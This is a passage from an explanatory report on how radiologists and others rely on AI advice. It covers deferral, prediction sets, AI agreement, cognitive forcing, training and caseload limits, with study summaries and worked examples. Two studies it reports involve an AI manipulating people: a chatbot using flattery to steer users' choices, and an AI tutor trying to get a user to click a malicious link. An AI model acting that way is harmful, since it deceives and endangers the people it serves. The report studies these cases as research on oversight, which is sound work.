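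Deferral protects people from bad advice on the cases they receive, but nobody reviews the rest. If Hospital A's AI handed all the hard scans to staff and settled the routine ones itself, all 40 of its wrong routine readings would get through, compared with the 16 that staff accept now. The hospital would give up some human oversight and rely on the system to hand over the right cases.

The choice of which cases to defer to people can also make them less accurate. Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods aimed to defer 10% of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A doctor who receives the deferred cases would therefore see a very different mix than in ordinary practice.

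Pesenti and colleagues tested how a lopsided mixture affects people by asking 226 participants to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw an even mixture and others saw mostly one kind. Those who saw mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind, whichever it was. An exploratory analysis suggests that they expected a more even mixture and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times.

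A deferral system can therefore be wrong about a person's accuracy even if its data on their past work are correct. Suppose it sends a scan to a radiologist because she usually reads 80% of such scans correctly and the AI reads 75%. If a lopsided queue lowers her accuracy to 70%, the system should have left the scan with the AI. It is unknown whether experienced radiologists would lose accuracy in this way, because Pesenti and colleagues had participants classify galaxies, a task they chose because it needs no expertise.

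### Prediction sets

Instead of giving one answer or none, an AI can list several candidates. The usual technique, conformal prediction, chooses the length of the list so that it contains the right answer in a promised share of cases. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) gives the procedure, which works like this for a promise of 90%:

1. Take some cases with known answers that the AI did not learn from, say 99 of them.
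2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to the right answer. A high score means that the AI did badly.
3. Put the scores in order and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose score would be 0.8 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 20%.

The list has one entry if the AI gives a fracture a probability of 96%, but two if it gives a fracture 50%, a growth plate 35% and an old injury 15%. A longer list works as a warning and shows the radiologist which alternatives to consider.

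But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so like an average error rate, it can hide poor performance on hard ones. If the list contains the right answer for 97% of routine scans and 62% of hard ones, and a fifth of scans are hard, the average is 90%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) found this pattern in a test on ordinary photographs mixed with 10% distorted ones. Every method met the 90% target overall, but standard prediction sets fell short on the images where the model was unreliable. The paper's own methods did better on those images without making the lists longer.

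The promise also holds only on average across the sets of known cases that a hospital might have used in the first step. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that an unlucky set can give poor results, and a hospital usually has only one set.

How much the lists help depends on how people use them. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. Longer lists can only help the expert, but they can hurt the guesser. A tired radiologist who always picks the first entry would fit neither extreme, and the list would help her no more than a single answer.

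### When two AIs agree

A hospital could also run two AIs and treat disagreement as a warning. Suppose each is right on 70% of hard scans and their errors are unrelated. They would agree on 58% of these scans and be right on 84% of those (0.49 ÷ 0.58). But if the same shadows often mislead both, they might be right together on 65% of scans and wrong together on 25%. They would then agree on 90% of scans but be right on only 72% of those.

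In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) used two trivia tournaments to study how people respond to agreement. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players answered each bonus question, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were real systems that made their own mistakes. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of their two AIs' answers.

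Teams that were right at first switched to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Teams that were wrong at first usually switched if an AI had the right answer, but they failed to switch 64.5% of the time if the other AI had made the same mistake as them.

Agreement between the AIs was still useful most of the time. A researcher watched recordings of the tournaments and noted why teams said they changed their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in about 55% of revisions, and all of those revisions were right. This is hard to reconcile with the cases where a wrong consensus misled teams, unless those teams gave other reasons. The figures are also observational, and AIs probably agree more on easy questions, so some of the apparent value of agreement may come from the questions being easier.

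Confidence scores were a much worse guide. Revisions that relied on them were right only 52.3% of the time, partly because a score of 90% from one AI didn't mean the same thing as 90% from another. For example, one AI was 90% confident that the answer to a question was "Willy Wonka" when the correct answer was "Christ".

In another part of the game, AIs could answer without permission, but teams could make them step back by muting them. Teams muted them up to 30% more on topics where AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving the AIs on would have. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal, often after an AI had already lost points for the team.

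### Splitting one AI's advice

A single AI can give what looks like a second opinion by showing what it concluded from each kind of evidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw the AI's separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, a third saw explanations, and a fourth saw both.

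People made the right decision 61.8% of the time when they saw only the plain advice, 63.1% when they saw separate assessments without explanations, and 66.9% when they saw separate assessments with explanations. Most of the 5.1-point gain between the first and last groups came from following the AI more. People who saw the assessments with explanations followed 77.4% of right advice, compared with 67.8% for plain advice, but they also followed 64.6% of wrong advice, compared with 56.2%. They would have been right 75% of the time by always following the AI.

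The separate assessments changed behavior only when they agreed:

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessments agreed** | | |
| Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| **Assessments disagreed** | | |
| Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People treated agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, although both came from the same model and the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Disagreement could have served as a warning, but it had no effect. Participants may not deserve blame for this, because disagreement did not predict errors in this experiment and nobody had told them what it meant. People might use disagreement better in a system where it did predict errors, particularly if the display stated how often the AI was wrong when its assessments disagreed.

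### When the warning fails along with the answer

The most serious objection to all these methods is that an AI's confidence comes from the same training as its answers, so a change that makes the answers worse can also make the confidence less reliable. Harris and colleagues explain that conventional classifiers are built on the assumption that every input belongs to a category they were trained on. A model trained only on cats and dogs may therefore label a squirrel as a cat with high confidence. The X-ray model that gave a wrong reading with 99.3% confidence at an Australian hospital may have had a similar problem.

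Prediction sets can fail in the same way, because their guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease. On patients from the original dataset, the models' sets contained the right answer for 80% to 98% of patients, and four of the five met the 90% target. On patients from a different dataset, none reached 25%, though picking one of the two possible answers at random would be right about 50% of the time. The second dataset was a deliberate stress test, so the drop might be smaller when a model moves between hospitals in ordinary use.

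A warning that fails under shift can be worse than no warning, because people learn to rely on its absence. Take the software that reads wrist X-rays, which is wrong on 5% of adults and 30% of children. Suppose its warnings catch 80% of its errors on adults but only 20% on children. Staff accept half of all errors when there is no warning system. Once they have one, they accept 20% of the errors that carry a warning and 70% of those that don't. For 2,000 patients this gives:

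| | Adults (1,400) | Children (600) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Accepted with no warning system | 35 | 90 | 125 |
| Wrong readings that carry a warning | 56 | 36 | 92 |
| Accepted with the warning system | 21 | 108 | 129 |

The warnings work well for adults, reducing acceptance from 50% to 30%, but acceptance for children rises to 60%. The total barely changes, while the covariance rises from zero to about 1.6% of all decisions (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.30). A hospital that tested the warnings only on adults would miss the increase among children and conclude that the warnings were very successful.

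Some of these failures are easy to prevent without estimating the AI's confidence. If developers trained the software only on adults, they can block it from reading X-rays of anyone under 18. A rule like this works for differences that somebody has thought of and recorded, such as age or scanner model, but not for a new virus or a gradual change in how technicians position patients. To handle those, a hospital would need regular checks of the AI's accuracy or staff trained to expect such shifts.

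### Taking help away from those who need it

Withholding advice has a drawback even when the AI's confidence is accurate, because people may need advice most when the AI is unsure. In the trivia tournaments, teams had no first answer, or little confidence in one, about half the time. They adopted an AI's answer in 96.3% of these cases, and Gor and colleagues report that the AI was right in 73.4% of them. A rule that kept the AIs silent whenever players were unsure would have avoided the wrong answers but lost most of the right ones.

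Withholding advice may mainly harm less experienced people. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that people with little confidence in their own expertise must then make a hard decision and also work out why the AI has not advised them. If they then accept less of its advice on other cases, as tended to happen in the experiment, they lose help on those cases too.

A low confidence score shows that the AI may be wrong, but whether to withhold its reading also depends on how well the person would do without it. If the AI is right on 60% of a certain kind of scan, a trainee who gets 45% right should probably still see its reading, with a clear warning. A specialist who gets 85% right may be better off without it. A hospital that uses one threshold for everybody will therefore withhold too much from the trainee or show too much to the specialist. To set separate thresholds, it would need to know how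 accurate each of them is on hard scans without the AI, and few hospitals will have that information unless they set out to collect it.

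## Can a different review procedure stop deference from rising in hard cases?

A hospital that can't make its AI more reliable on hard scans can still change how its staff review the AI's readings. It could have radiologists record their own reading first, delay showing them the AI's reading, train them on the AI's failures, or give them fewer scans. Any of these may reduce the share of AI errors that staff accept. But a procedure can also do that by making staff reject more of the AI's readings overall, including correct ones.

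Take Hospital A's 200 hard scans, on which the AI gives 140 right readings and 60 wrong ones. Here are two invented procedures that each cut accepted errors from 48 to 36:

| | Now | Staff reject more of everything | Staff reject mostly wrong readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right readings accepted (of 140) | 140 | 112 | 133 |
| Wrong readings accepted (of 60) | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Hard scans misread in total | 48 | 64 | 43 |

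If nothing changes on routine scans, both procedures halve the covariance between acceptance and AI error, but the first leaves patients worse off than before. This danger is realistic, because in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

### Answering before seeing the advice

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise.

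On findings that radiologists rarely dispute, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). This looks more like relying on the AI less overall than judging better when to trust it, though with so few radiologists both differences could be chance. If the differences are real, answering first raises accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings.

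Answering before seeing the AI's flag made more difference on findings that are hard to interpret. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 73% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 64% of the time if they answered first. The two rates were almost the same for other findings. So answering first may weaken deference mainly in hard cases. But experts often disagree about the right answer on the hard findings, so it is unclear whether the radiologists were right to resist the flags.

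People who have committed to an answer also tend to keep it. The eight radiologists revised only 5% of the findings on which they had first disagreed with the AI. *First Impressions* (2026) similarly reports that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they saw the summaries before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often made no revisions after seeing the summary.

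When the AI is strong, that reluctance can lower accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after working out their own answers to written cases. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The last two scores did not differ significantly, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87%, so most physicians had little to gain from resisting its advice.

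The trial also showed that a language model's second opinion may not be independent if the model has seen the physician's answer. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. A physician who has misjudged a hard case could therefore mistake a repetition of her own error for confirmation. The software should withhold her answer from the AI until the AI has finished its own analysis.

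Answering first may still be worthwhile when people are rushed, since it seemed to limit the effect of the timer in the alien-medicine puzzles.

Changing the advice people see after their first answer has had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues (2024) gave 400 people logic questions and asked them to estimate numbers from images. After answering, participants saw a language model's advice with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. In some contexts, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

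### Making people ask or wait

Answering first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick judgments to push people to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared it with two others. In one, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the other, they waited 30 seconds for it while they saw a message that the AI was processing the image.

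The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The three forcing procedures gave similar results, so Buçinca and colleagues combined them:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
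| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

With cognitive forcing, people accepted fewer of the AI's errors but did no better overall. The averages are uncertain by several points, but they suggest that people became more selective about when to follow the AI, and that this was not just another general fall in reliance. If people had simply ignored the AI more often, they would probably have done about as well on those meals as people without one. To raise their score from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong, they would then have had to ignore it on about 46% of meals. That would have lowered their overall score to about 50%, but it was actually 57%.

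In the cases the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The AI's mistakes were also unrelated to how hard the meals were, so the experiment can't show whether forcing helps most in hard cases.

Participants rated the forcing procedures as more complex, and those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy mental effort improved more than others on the full task, which included spotting the right ingredient and choosing a replacement, but both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient. A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 scans also adds more than eight hours of waiting, while delaying only the 200 hard ones adds less than two.

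Requiring more effort from users doesn't always reduce deference. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery, to steer their choices. People without protection followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%, but people who also had to write a reply did not differ significantly from those without protection. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The paper also cites work by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies.

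### Sending the AI's doubtful questions to people

A team could reserve human effort for questions where an AI reports low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence scored 69.3%, barely above the 68.9% the AI scored alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not identify those questions well.

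The researchers then tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence questions. Some participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Others worked on subtasks. The AI split each question into about nine parts, answered them and asked people for help with the parts it was unsure of, then combined everything into a final answer. This is how often the final answers were right:

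| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers helped people by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The gains differ by 12 points, with a margin of roughly 14 points either way, so the asymmetry is uncertain. The researchers interpret it as overreliance, but good information naturally helps more than bad, and people did no worse with the wrong answers than they had done alone. People did tend to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right, which is one sign of uncritical use.

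The subtasks showed no such asymmetry, mainly because they did not clearly help in either case. The researchers suggest that people relied less on the AI because they didn't see its answers. That explanation is doubtful, because the researchers also describe an interface that showed the AI's proposed answer to every part.

Splitting a question into subtasks can also leave out the part that most needs human review. In one deception test, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and people had to judge whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The AI that wrote the subtasks produced ten about gardening and none about the tutor's behavior. Subtasks worked better on questions that require several separate facts, raising accuracy from 45% to 55%. A team that uses this method should also ask the reviewer to answer the original question.

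### Training people to expect failures

Teaching doctors where AI fails could help with cases that look ordinary to them but are unlike the AI's training data. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions*, tested tutorials about these failures with members of the public. Among people who were already good at the task, some versions reduced overreliance on a model in cases unlike its training data. That makes sense, because knowing that the AI is weak is most useful to people who can find a better answer themselves.

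People can also practise with an aid that sometimes fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. More checking is a better sign than less acceptance, because checking can also confirm that the aid is right.

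Practice at finding an AI's mistakes can, however, make people trust it too little. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) had people look for mistakes in an AI's verdicts on eight hotel reviews, with feedback after each, before they judged other reviews with its help. The practice made the 234 participants no better at judging when to rely on the AI. They relied on it less and underestimated its accuracy, perhaps because it was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only a fifth of the later ones. A hospital that trains radiologists on examples of AI failures should also tell them how rare such failures are and in which kinds of scan they occur.

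Training doctors to catch their own mental shortcuts has had mixed results in studies without AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which such training helped mental health professionals diagnose bipolar disorder in children, and another study in which it did not reduce medical students' errors.

### Planting errors in live work

Airports keep testing their security screeners after training ends. Many use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little practice or feedback. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to work if they catch too few of the planted threats.

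A hospital could similarly plant wrong AI readings, but they would need to resemble the AI's real mistakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from one airport. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

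The flaws could also distort a comparison of easy and hard cases. In threats projected onto bags, flaws were less common when the image was cluttered or other items covered the threat. If planted AI errors follow the same pattern, staff will catch more of them on easy scans partly because the errors more often look fake there. Deference would then appear to rise in hard cases even if staff were equally willing to accept the AI's real errors in easy and hard cases.

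To avoid this, the hospital could reuse wrong readings that its AI has given, together with the old scans. It should include errors that staff missed at first, since a set of only the errors they caught would be too easy. Reusing old scans also keeps planted errors from affecting patients who are waiting for a diagnosis.

Planted threats at airports test whether screeners can spot a weapon, not whether they can reject bad advice, so the success of those tests doesn't show that planted AI errors would reduce deference. A hospital that planted errors would also have to track how often staff reject correct AI readings, in case the planted errors only make them suspicious of everything.

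### Limiting the caseload

None of these procedures gives a rushed radiologist more time, and several take time away. A limit on caseload addresses the rush directly. Take the earlier example in which 30% of scans arrive in busy periods and staff accept 59% of AI errors then, compared with 41% in quiet periods. Suppose that a limit brings the busy figure down to 41%:

| | Accepted errors without the limit | Accepted errors with the limit |
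|---|---|---|
| AI errs on 10% of scans at all times | 4.6% of scans | 4.1% of scans |
| AI errs on 20% of scans in busy periods | 6.4% of scans | 5.3% of scans |

The limit prevents twice as many accepted errors if the AI also does worse in busy periods. But some patients would wait longer for results, and a late diagnosis can do more harm than the error the limit was meant to prevent.

A hospital could instead set aside more time for hard scans. If radiologists spent one minute less on each of 800 routine scans, they would have four more minutes for each of the 200 hard ones. They might then miss more of the 40 wrong readings among the routine scans, so the hospital would have to check for missed errors in both groups. The extra minutes may also not help much at first if a radiologist has just been rushing, since people in the puzzle experiment kept hurrying after the timer was gone.

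### What the EU and US rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them for effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

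Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 applies from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Under either timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply to a hospital's image-reading software in December 2026.

Awareness alone may not achieve much. Students in Skitka's flight task who had been told they must verify every instruction still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

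US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, provided that doctors can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), revised in January 2026, excludes software for time-critical decisions from this exemption because a doctor may have no time for such a review. This exclusion depends on the type of decision rather than the doctor's workload, yet a doctor with 12 patients waiting may be just as rushed over a routine decision. Software that analyses medical images falls outside the exemption however much time the doctor has.

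Neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance requires anyone to measure how often staff accept an AI's errors, or to compare that rate between easy and hard cases or quiet and busy periods. Neither limits caseloads. The AI Act does require makers to state their system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. A hospital could combine those figures with its own measurements of how often its staff accept the AI's errors.

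### An example rule for one hospital

A radiology department could adopt a rule like this:

1. Sort scans in advance into routine and hard. A scan is hard if the image is blurred, the scanner is a new model or the AI's training data included few similar patients. Also record whether more than 20 scans were waiting, which makes four conditions in total.
2. Each quarter, have two radiologists reread a random sample of 200 scans from each condition without the AI, and check their readings against biopsies and later scans where possible. Use the results to estimate how often the AI is wrong and how often staff reject its right readings.
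3. Add 100 old scans from each condition to the normal queue, with wrong readings that the AI really gave. For a random half of them, ask the radiologist for her own reading before she sees the AI's.
4. Multiply the AI's error rate by the acceptance rate in each condition. If the result is above 5% of scans, change the review procedure for that condition within a month.
5. Try the change on a random half of those scans for a quarter, and keep it only if staff misread fewer scans in total.

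At three minutes per reading, this would take about 100 hours a quarter, so a small department might do it once a year. The 5% threshold is only an example, and it should be lower where a missed diagnosis could be fatal. The results will also be rough, since with 100 planted errors, an acceptance rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

At Hospital A, the figure would be 2% for routine scans (5% × 40%) and 24% for hard ones (30% × 80%), so the department would have to act on the hard scans. The radiologists' first readings would help it decide how. If they mostly gave up correct readings after seeing the AI's wrong ones, cognitive forcing or better training in the AI's weaknesses might help. If they had mostly misread the scans before seeing the AI's readings, the department would need a second radiologist or another kind of scan.
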